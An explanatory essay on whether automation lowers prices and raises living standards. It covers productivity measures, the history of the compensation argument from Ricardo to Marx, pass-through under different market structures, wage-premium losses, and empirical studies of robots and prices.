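# Whether automation lowers prices and raises living standards

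## The argument and the terms it uses

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. A task is one of the steps of work that together make a product, such as spinning the yarn for a shirt, welding a car door or reading an insurance claim. Most jobs consist of many tasks, so a machine usually takes over only part of a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe automation as letting capital (equipment, buildings, software) replace labour in tasks that labour used to do. Plenty of new technology is not automation. A better seed, for example, lets the same farmer grow more wheat without taking over any of the farmer's tasks.

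For two centuries, the usual defence of automation has been that machines cut costs, competition among sellers turns lower costs into lower prices, and lower prices let people live better, even those whose work the machines took over. The same argument now appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed, the country's central bank) in 2026, has predicted that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force", meaning that it will slow the rise in prices (quoted in Kedia, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*).

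The argument has five premises:

1. Automation lowers the cost of production. A machine that costs nearly as much as the wages it saves barely does.
2. Lower costs reach buyers as lower prices. Economists call the share that gets through "pass-through", and a firm without rivals may keep much of the saving.
3. Lower prices raise real income, on a proper measure of it.
4. The gain reaches most people, including those whose work the machines took over.
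5. The gain outweighs losses in health, security and happiness.

These premises can fail separately. If premise 1 fails, there is no gain to share. If premise 2 fails, the gain exists but stays with the seller. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say reasoned in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, that when the price of a machine-made product stays the same, the producer keeps the saving and the consumer loses nothing, and when the price drops, the consumer gains the full amount of the drop. Premises 1 to 3 could all hold while premise 4 fails, if displaced workers lose more in wages than they save through lower prices. Premise 5 is harder than the others because it requires weighing a gain in purchasing power against things that nobody buys or sells.

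### Productivity and cost

Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to produce it. Statisticians measure it in two main ways, and premise 1 depends on the difference between them. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of all inputs combined (labour, capital and materials).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, illustrates the difference with three invented firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten employees dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two employees also dig a mile a day, using an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight employees, so Bob and Alice spend the same on each mile and their TFP is equal. Carlos also has two employees and an excavator, but they dig a mile and a half a day,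 perhaps because of better scheduling or training. His TFP is 50% higher than Bob's, and each mile costs him a third less.

Bob's case is awkward for the argument because he has automated the work of eight people without lowering the cost of a trench. A real firm would have no reason to buy that excavator, so suppose instead that it cost as much as seven employees. Bob would then dig a mile for a tenth less than Alice, which is reason enough to buy it, and eight of the ten diggers would still be out of that job. Automation can therefore save little money and still displace many workers. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always reduces labour's share of value added (the value of output less the cost of bought-in materials), and it may reduce the demand for labour even while it raises productivity.

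The link from TFP to cost is a simple division:

cost per unit = price of a bundle of inputs ÷ TFP

Cost per unit therefore grows at roughly the growth rate of input prices minus that of TFP. If wages and machine prices rise by 3% in a year while TFP rises by 1%, the cost of a trench rises by about 2%. Without the productivity gain it would have risen by 3%, a difference that invoices and price tags don't show.

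### Money income, real income and the price level

Money income is the number of dollars a person receives. Real income is what those dollars will buy, and statisticians calculate it by dividing money income by a price index, which is a weighted average of prices. A real wage is a wage divided by the same index. The price level is the average of all prices, and inflation is the rate at which it rises. A relative price is the price of one product compared with the prices of others, such as the price of a yard of cloth measured in haircuts.

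In a simple example economy, people buy only cloth and haircuts. Everyone earns $100 a day, and a yard of cloth and a haircut cost $10 each, so a day's wage can buy five of each. Then a machine halves the total cost of making cloth, while barbers work as before. Competition keeps each price equal to cost. The table gives three possible outcomes, which differ only in what happens to money.

| | Before the machine | After, if wages stay at $100 | After, if the price level stays put | After, if the price level rises 2% |
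|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day's wage | $100 | $100 | $133.33 | $136.00 |
| Yard of cloth | $10 | $5 | $6.67 | $6.80 |
| Haircut | $10 | $10 | $13.33 | $13.60 |
| Five yards and five haircuts | $100 | $75 | $100 | $102 |
| Baskets that a day's wage buys | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

In all three cases, real income rises by a third and the price of cloth relative to haircuts falls by half. A yard of cloth used to exchange for one haircut and now exchanges for half of one. The whole gain comes from cheaper cloth if wages are fixed, and from higher wages if the price level is fixed, in which case the dollar price of haircuts also rises.

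If 2% inflation continues for 21 years with no further inventions, a yard of cloth will cost $10.10, more than it did before the machine. But a day's wage will be about $202 by then, so a yard will take a twentieth of a day's work, down from a tenth before the machine.

The table assumes that the weavers whom the machine replaced found other work at the going wage, which is premise 4. It also leaves out people whose income is a fixed sum of money, for whom the outcomes are not equally good. A pension of $50 a day bought half a basket before the machine. It buys two-thirds of a basket if prices fall, and slightly less than half if the central bank brings about 2% inflation.

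In practice, central banks make it much more likely that real wages rise through higher money wages than through lower prices. The Fed, like many other central banks, aims for inflation of 2% a year. When falling costs pull inflation below that target, it lowers interest rates. People and firms then borrow and spend more, employers compete for workers, and wages and other prices rise until average prices are rising by 2% a year again. Kedia, a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes this as offsetting lower production costs with "compensating stimulus", and thinks a framework that let those costs show up as lower prices is worth discussing. Real wages grow at about the rate of money wage growth minus inflation. If productivity allows real wages to grow by 1.5% a year, flat money wages would require prices to fall by 1.5% a year, whereas 2% inflation requires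 money wages to grow by about 3.5%.

Whether the price level fell is the wrong test of whether automation made people better off, because a productivity boom may even make prices rise faster. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech by the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains why. Higher productivity lowers firms' costs, which pushes inflation down. It also leads people to expect higher incomes, so they spend and invest more now, which pushes inflation up. In the textbook model that Musalem uses, the effect of lower costs tends to be larger if the faster growth is brief, and the effect of extra spending can be larger if it lasts. Expectations alone can also raise inflation. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) reports a simulation by the bank's economists in which households and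 firms become convinced that a productivity boom is coming, and inflation can rise before any gain has arrived.

Warsh seems to accept much of this, despite the talk of disinflation. In Newsquawk's summary of his July remarks, *Fed Chair Warsh says recent inflation data is an imperfect gauge* (2026), he says that whether AI will be inflationary is up to the Fed. He also told senators that the Fed would ask whether price rises had spread beyond a single category, such as oil and gas, to "the generalized price level", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump*. He was distinguishing a relative price from the price level.

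Past inflation rates are a poor guide to automation's effect on prices, because other things affect inflation at the same time. Enthusiasts often cite the late 1990s, when computers raised US productivity growth and core inflation (which excludes food and energy) fell from about 3% towards 2%. But Musalem points out that the Fed kept its interest rate above 5% during this period, and that expanding trade, healthier public finances and a recession in Asia that cut commodity prices also pushed inflation down. Better evidence comes from comparing the price of an automated product with other prices and with wages, and then checking whose incomes rose.

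### Where the argument came from

The claim that cheaper goods compensate workers for machinery was common among economists of the early nineteenth century. Say admitted that a new machine throws people out of work, but replied that machines spread slowly, that building them takes labour, and that the displaced workers, as consumers, pay less for what they used to make. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, agreed. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, and he was still defending the point in 1820 in a letter to his fellow economist J. R. McCulloch, according to Piero Sraffa's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. But he changed his mind, and in 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he wrote that replacing human labour with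 machinery "is often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". McCulloch, whom Ricardo had only just persuaded of the old view, complained bitterly.

Ricardo had reasoned that competition would push the price of a machine-made product down to its cost while money wages stayed the same, so labourers could buy more. The fixed-wage column of the table shows this case. He later thought his mistake was assuming that a country's gross income must rise whenever its net income does. He used "net income" to mean profits and rents, and "gross income" to mean the whole product, out of which employers also pay wages.

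His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is a stock of food and other necessaries used to pay the year's wages. The workers produce necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the stock and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessaries worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after he spends his usual £2,000, only £5,500 is left to pay wages, compared with £13,000 the year before. From then on the business needs to produce only £7,500 a year to replace that smaller stock and provide the same profit. Net income has not changed, but the gross product has halved and more than half of the workers have lost their jobs. Goods may well be cheaper, but that only helps people who still have an income to spend.

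Ricardo claimed only that this can happen. He said he had assumed a sudden invention, whereas real inventions come gradually and mostly absorb new savings. He added that cheaper goods make it easier for capitalists to save, and that those savings later employ more people. If a machine raises output enough that the gross product does not shrink, he argued, every class gains, including labourers, partly because the goods they buy are cheaper. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. He therefore gave up premise 4 as a general rule but did not dispute that machines make goods cheaper.

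The example depends on the old idea that a stock of goods, set aside in advance, limits how many workers an employer can hire. Modern economists reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that any rise in productivity ends up raising wages. They argue that wages depend on how much one more worker would add to output, and that automation can lower this amount while raising average output per worker. They suspect that Ricardo changed his mind because of events, above all the distress of handloom weavers as power looms spread, though the record shows no single moment when he did so.

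Karl Marx later attacked the older view, which he called the "theory of compensation". In *Capital Volume One*, he imagined a carpet factory that dismisses 50 of its 100 workers and spends their £1,500 of yearly wages on machinery, leaving none of that money to rehire them. If the machines had cost £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ at most about 16 of the 50. Marx argued that any who do find new jobs are hired with other, additional capital.

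Marx agreed with Say and Ricardo that an article made by machine is cheaper than the same article made by hand. They disagreed about who would have the wages to buy it. The old economists were very confident that lower costs would lead to lower prices. Say wrote that competition cheapens a product "to the full extent of the saving in the cost of production". Marx reprinted testimony that fits this claim poorly. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told a commission on trade unions that new self-acting tools had let him cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750, and that this had considerably increased his profits.

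## How a lower cost becomes a lower price

How much a machine lowers a price depends on how much it cuts the product's total cost and how much of that saving the seller has reason to pass on to buyers.

### What a machine saves

Economists often calculate the saving from automation with the "task model", which Restrepo sets out in the research review *Automation* (2023). In this model, a firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. If a welder earns $30 an hour and makes ten welds an hour, each weld costs $3, so the firm would use a robot that does the same weld for less. A new automation technology is a machine that can do a task no machine could do before. Firms adopt it whenever it is cheaper than the worker, even if only by a cent.

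The saving on the whole product is then roughly

fall in unit cost = share of cost spent on the automated tasks × percentage saved on them

Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and machines take over tasks that account for $20 of that. If the machines do those tasks for 30% less, the $20 becomes $14 and the product costs $94 to make, a 6% drop. Even a free machine could cut the cost by no more than $20, because the other $80 goes on work the machine doesn't do. To halve the total cost of cloth, the machine in the earlier example would have to take over tasks that account for at least half of that cost.

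The multiplication is exact if the firm keeps using every task in the same proportions. A firm that can use more of the cheaper task and less of the others will save slightly more. The extra saving is small because more of one task, such as welding, does little to make up for less of another, such as building the engine.

Statisticians look at the same thing from the side of prices. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, write out the accounting for each industry:

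growth of output price = sum over all inputs of (input's share of cost × growth of its price) − TFP growth

This is the earlier rule for unit cost, applied to prices and with inputs separated into various kinds of capital, labour, energy, materials and services. If labour makes up half of an industry's cost, wages rise by 4% and the prices of its other inputs rise by 2%, input prices add 3% to the output price. In the $100 example, wages and machine prices stay the same, and the firm spends 6% less on inputs to produce the same output. Its TFP rises by 6.4% (100 / 94 = 1.064), and its price falls by 6% if price equals cost.

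The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever the seller does with the saving. Statisticians measure TFP growth as the part of the price change that input prices don't explain, and they count profit as part of capital's earnings. If the firm keeps charging $100, the extra $6 of profit is recorded as a higher price of capital, which cancels the effect of higher TFP. Economists can use the formula to trace a price change to its sources, but not to tell whether competition forced the change.

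Automation itself can also change wages. In Restrepo's version of the model, the price of a product changes by labour's share of its cost times the change in wages, minus TFP growth. When machines make the economy more productive, employers bid wages up, and products whose own production has not changed become more expensive, as haircuts did in the earlier table. If markets are competitive and firms can buy as many machines as they want at a given cost, the whole productivity gain goes to workers as higher average real wages, though some groups of workers can still lose.

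### What the seller passes on

Automation usually starts with one firm. Suppose many firms sell the same product at its cost of $100, which includes an ordinary return on their capital, and one of them buys the machine, which lowers its cost to $94. It can keep charging $100 and make an extra $6 on each unit, because no rival can afford to charge less. Once the rivals have the machine too, they undercut one another to gain customers until the price falls to $94. Nasmyth's higher profits would fit the early stage of this process, although his testimony isn't enough to tell whether they lasted.

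Even perfect competition passes on the full saving only if the industry can expand without raising its costs. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, restate the classic formula, which economists first worked out for taxes. A tax on each unit works like a rise in unit cost, so the formula applies to savings as well:

pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply)

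An elasticity is the percentage by which quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Factories that can always build another production line have a very high elasticity of supply, so pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price, is close to 100%. If supply and demand are equally elastic, it is 50%. Winegrowers in a famous valley can't add more land, so if they all automate the picking, they will sell about as much wine as before at about the same price, and the landowners will keep most of the saving.

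Many firms have no exact rivals and charge more than the cost of making one more unit. How much of a cost saving they pass on depends on how their customers respond to price. The table compares the competitive case to three sellers who each charge $125 for a product that costs $100 to make.

| How the seller sets the price | Price when cost is $100 | Price when cost is $94 | Fall in price | Share of the $6 passed on |
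|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition, price equal to cost | $100 | $94 | $6.00 (6%) | 100% |
| Constant percentage markup, 25% over cost | $125 | $117.50 | $7.50 (6%) | 125% |
| Constant dollar margin, $25 over cost | $125 | $119 | $6.00 (4.8%) | 100% |
| Monopolist facing linear demand | $125 | $122 | $3.00 (2.4%) | 50% |

The seller with a constant percentage markup cuts its price by more than its cost fell, because the lower price is the most profitable one if the elasticity of demand for its product is always 5. Its profit per unit falls from $25 to $23.50, but if its rivals have not automated, it sells about 36% more units and its total profit rises by about 28%. Much of that growth may be sales taken from rivals, which is why Restrepo warns that the expansion of automating firms is weak evidence of automation's effect on the whole economy.

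A monopolist also cuts its price when its cost falls, because each extra sale then earns more. Suppose demand is linear, meaning that every extra dollar on the price loses the same number of sales. Nobody buys at $150, and the firm sells one more unit a day for each dollar it takes off. The most profitable price is then halfway between its cost and $150. At a cost of $100, the firm charges $125, sells 25 units and makes $625 a day. If its cost falls to $94, it would make $775 by keeping the price at $125, and the same by passing on the full $6 and selling 31 units. It does best by passing on $3, which lets it sell 28 units at $122 and make $784.

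The firm gets the larger share of the benefit, however. Its profit rises by $159 a day, while its customers' consumer surplus (the most they would have paid, less what they do pay) rises by $79.50. Weyl and Fabinger show that when a monopolist's cost changes slightly, the effect on buyers is the pass-through rate, here a half, times the effect on the monopolist. Together, the firm and its customers gain $238.50 a day. Of this, $150 is the machine's saving on the 25 units the firm was already making, and the rest comes from sales that the old price had discouraged.

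A market with a few firms falls in between. In the Cournot model, n firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. With linear demand and equal costs, pass-through is n ÷ (n + 1). If every firm automates, two firms pass on two-thirds of the saving, and ten pass on about nine-tenths. But the number of firms isn't enough to predict pass-through. Three sellers in the table have the same cost and the same $25 margin, yet they pass on between 50% and 125% of a saving. Albrecht and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Pass-Through with Price Dispersion*, similarly find that when sellers charge different prices for the same product, market structure determines the spread of margins and the elasticity of demand determines how those margins turn into prices.

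*Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks* (Sangani, 2023) suggests that the row with a constant dollar margin is the most realistic. Sangani measured how shop and petrol station prices respond to the cost of raw materials, using data on every petrol station in Perth, Australia, petrol in three other countries, and several foods. In nearly all cases, an extra dollar of cost eventually added about a dollar to the price. Perfect competition would also produce this result, but Sangani argues against that explanation because identical products sold at different prices and there was substantial evidence of prices above cost.

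This is encouraging for the second premise, but changes in raw material costs reach all the firms in a market at about the same time, whereas a new machine may belong to one firm for years. Sangani also leaves aside research on whether prices respond differently to rising and falling costs, which matters here because automation lowers costs. Studies that directly measure how machines affect prices are therefore a better test.

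If sellers keep their dollar margins constant, percentage price changes can also be misleading. A $6 cost saving, passed on in full, lowers the price of a $100 product by 6% but the price of a $200 version by only 3%.

### What the price cut is worth to a household

If the product takes up 5% of a household's budget and its price falls by 6%, the household's real income rises by about 5% × 6% = 0.3%. A household that spends $50,000 a year spends $2,500 on this product. The same quantity now costs $2,350, which leaves $150 for other things. The gain is slightly larger than this, since the household may buy more of the cheaper product. If a monopolist facing linear demand makes the product, the price falls by only 2.4% and the household gains about $60, while the firm's owners also gain.

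Consider a product that takes up 5% of household budgets, where machines take over tasks that make up 20% of its cost and do them for 30% less. If firms pass the whole saving on to buyers, real income rises by about 0.3% (5% × 20% × 30%), so automating one product, even very successfully, barely raises living standards. If machines took over a fifth of the cost of everything people buy, at the same 30% saving, real income would rise by about 6%.

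### Machines that barely beat the worker

The number of workers a machine displaces depends on how much work it takes over, while the fall in price depends on that and on how much cheaper the machine is than the workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for automation that displaces workers while saving little. If the machines in the example did the $20 of work for $19.40 instead of $14, the product's cost would fall by 60 cents. The household above would gain $15 a year instead of $150, and just as many workers would lose their tasks. Bob's excavator in the earlier example was a milder case of so-so automation.

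Savings tend to be small when the machine barely works, or when the workers it replaces are not scarce and so cost little. Some firms misjudge the saving. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu's example is Tesla, whose attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant led to delays and malfunctions and was later called a mistake by Elon Musk. But firms can also adopt so-so automation without making a mistake. A machine that gradually improves will at some point be a few cents cheaper than the worker, and a cost-cutting firm will then switch.

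So-so automation looks better after its machines improve. Restrepo distinguishes automation from improvements to machines that already do a task, such as replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Those improvements cut costs without displacing anybody from the task. If the price of the $19.40 machine later halves, the product becomes another $9.70 cheaper. So the displacement can come years before most of the price cut, and a study that covers only the moment of adoption will miss much of the benefit.

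### Machines that replace well-paid jobs

Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere. A union contract or a licensing rule may keep the wage up, or the employer may pay extra to motivate its workers. Economists call this extra pay a "rent". It does not include higher pay for scarce skills, or for work that is dangerous or unpleasant.

Suppose that a worker earns $27 an hour in such a job and could earn $20 elsewhere, and that a machine can do an hour of the work for $24. The firm saves $3 an hour by switching, and competition may pass all of it on to buyers, but the worker loses $7 an hour. The economy is $4 an hour worse off, because it spends $24 on a machine to free labor worth only $20 elsewhere. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu says in Dizikes's *Study* (2026), an article for MIT News.

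In most models of such wage premiums, eliminating the jobs that pay them makes an economy less efficient. Firms hire until the last worker adds only as much value as the wage, so the last worker in a $27-an-hour job adds $27 an hour and the last worker in a $20 job adds $20. The higher wage already leaves too few of the better-paid jobs, and automating them moves more people into work where they produce less.

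In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, May 2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) estimate how much this has mattered in the United States. They argue that firms first automate jobs that pay a wage premium, because replacing those workers saves the most money. Their data cover 1980 to 2016, with workers sorted into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country.

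They measure automation in 49 industries by how much of the fall in labour's share of value added goes along with the use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and attribute that part to the automation of routine jobs. They measure the premium by comparing wages within each group. Losses were much larger between the 70th and 90th percentiles of a group's wages than in the bottom 40%. This suggests that the better-paid jobs were automated, because if machines had taken only ordinary jobs, everyone in an exposed group would have lost about the same percentage. The gap implies that the automated jobs had paid 37% more than the workers' alternatives, or 28% after adjusting for how pleasant the jobs were.

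They checked this by tracking moves between industries and occupations, using several indicators of which jobs pay a premium, including how much pay workers lose after displacement and how rarely they quit. The indicators gave premiums from 19% to 45%, and a joint estimate with the full model gave 35%.

They assumed that every kind of automation cut the cost of a task by 30%, a figure from research on industrial robots. On that assumption, automation's cost savings raised US TFP by 3% between 1980 and 2016. The loss of high-premium jobs offset 60% to 90% of this, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3% over 36 years. Total US TFP rose by about 30% in that time, so in their account nearly all of that growth came from other technologies.

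A simplified version of their formula comes close to these results. The table is for a worker who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere and a machine that costs 30% less than the worker's actual wage.

| Wage premium | Hourly wage | Machine, per hour of work | Saving to the firm | Saving to the economy | Share of saving offset | Offset in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24 | $16.80 | $7.20 | $3.20 | 56% | 60% |
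| 35% | $27 | $18.90 | $8.10 | $1.10 | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | $30 | $21.00 | $9.00 | −$1.00 | 111% | over 100% (TFP falls) |

The result is therefore very sensitive to the assumed 30% cost saving and the estimated 35% premium. With that premium, a machine has to be at least 26% cheaper than the worker before the economy gains anything, and the assumed saving is only just above that. If the true saving were 50%, the offset would be about half. Acemoglu and Restrepo say they used the robot figure for the saving throughout because they lacked detailed data on other technologies. The premium estimate has a standard error of 12 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 11% to 59%. By the table's arithmetic, an 11% premium would offset only a third of the savings, so the published range of 60% to 90% understates the uncertainty in the data.

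The conclusion also depends on how employers and workers set pay. If a union and a firm bargain over the number of jobs as well as the wage, they may settle on an efficient number of jobs, in which case the argument no longer applies. The estimate also counts later improvements in machines that already do a task as gains from other technologies, so it leaves out gains that automation may have made possible.

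Even if the estimate is right, prices could still have fallen. In the model, product prices reflect the firm's full saving, including the wage premiums it no longer pays. Buyers pay less, but much of their gain comes out of the pay of the workers who used to make the product, many of whom are buyers themselves. By the same estimates, automation raised average real wages in the US by only about 0.5% over the whole period, compared with 4.5% if no premiums had been lost.

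The effect may be getting weaker. Acemoglu and Restrepo find suggestive evidence that automation destroyed more of these premiums early in the period than later, possibly because firms automated the jobs with the highest premiums first.

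## Measured price effects of machines

When a product gets cheaper after its makers automate, the cause may be something else, such as cheaper materials or new competition from imports. Economists try to separate the causes by comparing industries or firms that automated a lot with those that automated little. These comparisons measure automation's effect on relative prices, not on the overall price level.

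### Robots in 17 countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, or roughly 5% in total over the 14 years. They also found that robots lowered output prices and raised total factor productivity, so the machines saved more than they cost.

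The price result has not held up well. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran the analysis with the original code and checked which industries drove the result. The original study ranked every industry in every country by how many robots it added per million hours worked, and used the rank, from 0 to 1, in place of the number of robots. With all industries included, the price estimate is −0.510, which means that over the 14 years, prices in the top-ranked industry fell by about 40% relative to prices in the bottom-ranked one.

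An industry at the 95th percentile of robot adoption added 7.8 more robots per million hours worked than the median industry, and those robots were associated with prices estimated to be about 20% lower. That difference is too large for the robots to explain. A million hours is a year's work for about 600 people, so even if each robot did the work of five people and cost nothing, the wage bill would fall by only about 6.5%, and total cost by less.

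The likely explanation is that the comparison picks up other differences between industries. Nearly all the robots went to factories. Manufacturing industries added 1.967 robots per million hours on average, while farming, mining, construction, utilities, and education and research added 0.084. Robot use barely changed in most industries, but the ranking gave the gap of 0.087 robots per million hours between the 5th percentile and the median the same weight as the gap of 7.8 between the median and the 95th percentile. So the study largely compared factories with farms, schools and building sites, whose prices change differently for many reasons besides robots.

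Bekhtiar and colleagues repeated the estimates for manufacturing alone. They also used industry fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between industries by comparing, for example, car-making in one country with car-making in another.

| Industries included | Estimate without fixed effects | Estimate with fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −0.510 (about 40% lower) | −0.222 (about 20% lower) |
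| Manufacturing only | −0.032 (about 3% lower) | −0.234 (about 21% lower) |

Only the −0.510 estimate is statistically significant. Bekhtiar and colleagues' estimates are too imprecise to establish their conclusion that robots had no effect on prices within manufacturing. The −0.032 estimate has a standard error of 0.126, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter. With fixed effects, the estimated fall is about a fifth in both samples, which again seems too large for robots alone to have caused.

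Graetz and Michaels tried to isolate the effect of robots on prices with two instruments, which are characteristics that make an industry more likely to buy robots but should not affect its prices in any other way. The first was the share of an industry's hours in jobs that robots could replace, and the second was how much reaching and handling the work involved, both measured in the United States in 1980. The second instrument fails within manufacturing, where industries with more reaching and handling added fewer robots. Neither can be combined with industry fixed effects, because each has only one value per industry.

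When Bekhtiar and colleagues also accounted for the age and sex of the workforce, robots did raise labour productivity and TFP in manufacturing, but the effect on prices was still statistically insignificant. This result is consistent with firms keeping the gain, or with the data being too noisy to detect a modest fall in prices. For 2008 to 2015 they found no significant effects, and they recommend that future studies use data on individual firms.

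Errors in price indexes also distort industry statistics. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the value of what an industry produces by a price index, so an index that overstates price increases understates output and productivity. This can make prices and productivity seem to move in opposite directions when they do not. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares consumer price indexes with producer and import indexes and finds that the consumer indexes show less inflation in rapidly changing industries. It estimates that standard figures understate TFP growth by 1.4 percentage points in durable manufacturing, which includes cars and computers, and by 0.3 points in other manufacturing. Industry studies may therefore miss part of the fall in prices where technology is changing fastest.

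### Machinery in French factories

In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022) used records covering every French manufacturing firm and plant to study investment in industrial equipment from 1995 to 2017. They first ran event studies comparing firms that invested with others in the same narrow industry, before and after the investment. After investing, firms sold more, exported more and employed more people. Their export prices fell, as did their competitors' employment.

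The investing firms and the others had been on similar paths beforehand, which is reassuring, but a firm may still buy machines because its orders have just jumped, and those orders would then explain its growth. To address this, Aghion and colleagues used the fact that French importers tend to buy machines from particular foreign suppliers. When a supplier gains market share in other European countries, its machines have probably become better or cheaper, which benefits its existing French customers whatever is happening to their own sales. The method imitates an experiment that randomly gives some firms cheaper machines. Using it, Aghion and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in automation raised a firm's sales by about 0.37%.

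The paper does not give a causal estimate for prices because its supplier method lacked the statistical power to measure them. Across industries, a 1% increase in machinery is associated with prices 0.11% to 0.20% lower. The abstract lists lower consumer prices among the effects of investment, which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support.

The correlation could understate or overstate how much machines lower prices. Rising demand leads firms to invest and also pushes prices up, which would hide part of the fall. An industry with better designs or better management may both invest more and charge less, and the correlation would then wrongly attribute some of its lower prices to machines.

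The sales figures provide some indirect support. Across whole industries, a 1% increase in automation raised sales by about 0.98%. Buyers do not usually switch that much between kinds of product, say from furniture to clothing, without large price changes, and prices fell only modestly. But they do switch between a French product and a similar foreign one over small price differences. Aghion and colleagues calculate that ordinary estimates of how readily buyers do this can account for both the price falls and the large sales gains. Consistent with this, investment raised sales and employment in industries that compete with imports and had no significant effect on either in industries that mostly do not.

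Profits also rose, while wages stayed about the same, so the gain seems to have been split between buyers and owners. Each share can't be calculated from the study because the cost saving is unknown.

### Evidence that firms keep part of the gain

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, also studied French manufacturers, from 1994 to 2013, but looked only at industrial robots. They identified robot users from customs records, since France makes few robots. Of about 57,000 firms, 859 imported robots at least once, and these were large firms. Among firms that operated throughout the period, robot importers came to account for 8% of manufacturing jobs and 14% of value added.

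Robot importers had been growing faster than other firms before they bought the robots. Afterwards, their sales no longer grew faster than other firms' sales, and their employment advantage shrank. This suggests that firms that are already growing tend to buy robots, so simply comparing them with other firms makes robots look better for sales and jobs than they are.

To find the effect of the robots themselves, Bonfiglioli and colleagues measured how exposed firms were to robots before buying any. A firm counted as highly exposed if many of its workers did jobs that robots can do and other firms in its industry already used many robots. Higher exposure reduced employment and raised productivity. Its effect on sales was positive but not statistically significant.

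They interpret the weak effect on sales as a sign that firms passed on only part of the saving, because a firm that cuts its prices to match a fall in costs should sell considerably more. For example, the seller in the earlier table with a constant percentage markup cuts its price by 6%, and its revenue rises by about 28% if its rivals have not automated. They also found some evidence that exposure to robots raised reported profits and had only weak effects on export prices, which fits this interpretation.

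In an extension of their model, a firm that automates gains a technological lead over its rivals, which lets it charge a higher markup. This gives firms a reason to automate even when the saving is small.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A positive effect that is not statistically significant may still be real, and sales can grow less than expected because customers care little about price. Export prices cover only what a firm sells abroad. The data also omit the two largest French carmakers, and the car industry is among the heaviest users of robots.

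*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023), the last draft before the *Economic Journal* published the article in 2024, also leaves the argument about pass-through out of its abstract and introduction. These still report the job losses and the gain in labour productivity, but they no longer discuss prices, profits or markups. Economists who cite the paper as evidence that robot users keep the gain are relying on the earlier version.

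The two French studies reach different conclusions about jobs. Bonfiglioli and colleagues think the other team found job gains because industrial equipment includes many machines that help workers without replacing them. By the same reasoning, the price correlation of 0.11% to 0.20% applies to factory machinery in general, and automation that replaces workers may have a larger or smaller effect on prices.

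Other studies find that robots help the strongest firms most. *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (Joel Stiebale, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner, 2020) covers manufacturers in six European countries. In industries that adopted more robots, the firms that were already the most productive raised their productivity, markups and profits, while less profitable firms tended to do worse. *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Hamid Firooz, Zheng Liu and Yajie Wang, 2022) links robots to a growing share of sales at the largest firms in the United States. The paper's explanation is that automation has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more units.

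Buyers can gain even when markups rise. The monopolist in the earlier table passed on half of its saving, yet its markup rose from 25% to about 30% over cost. The European evidence is therefore consistent with firms passing on some of their savings or none. In the longer run, weaker rivals may close or stop investing, which would remove the competition that pushes prices down towards cost.

### How much innovators keep

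The studies above cover particular machines over periods of 10 to 20 years. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated how the gains from all innovation in the United States from 1948 to 2001 were split between innovators and everyone else. "Schumpeterian profits", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are profits above an ordinary return on capital that a firm earns from having something new. Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total gain. They captured about 7% at first, but their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

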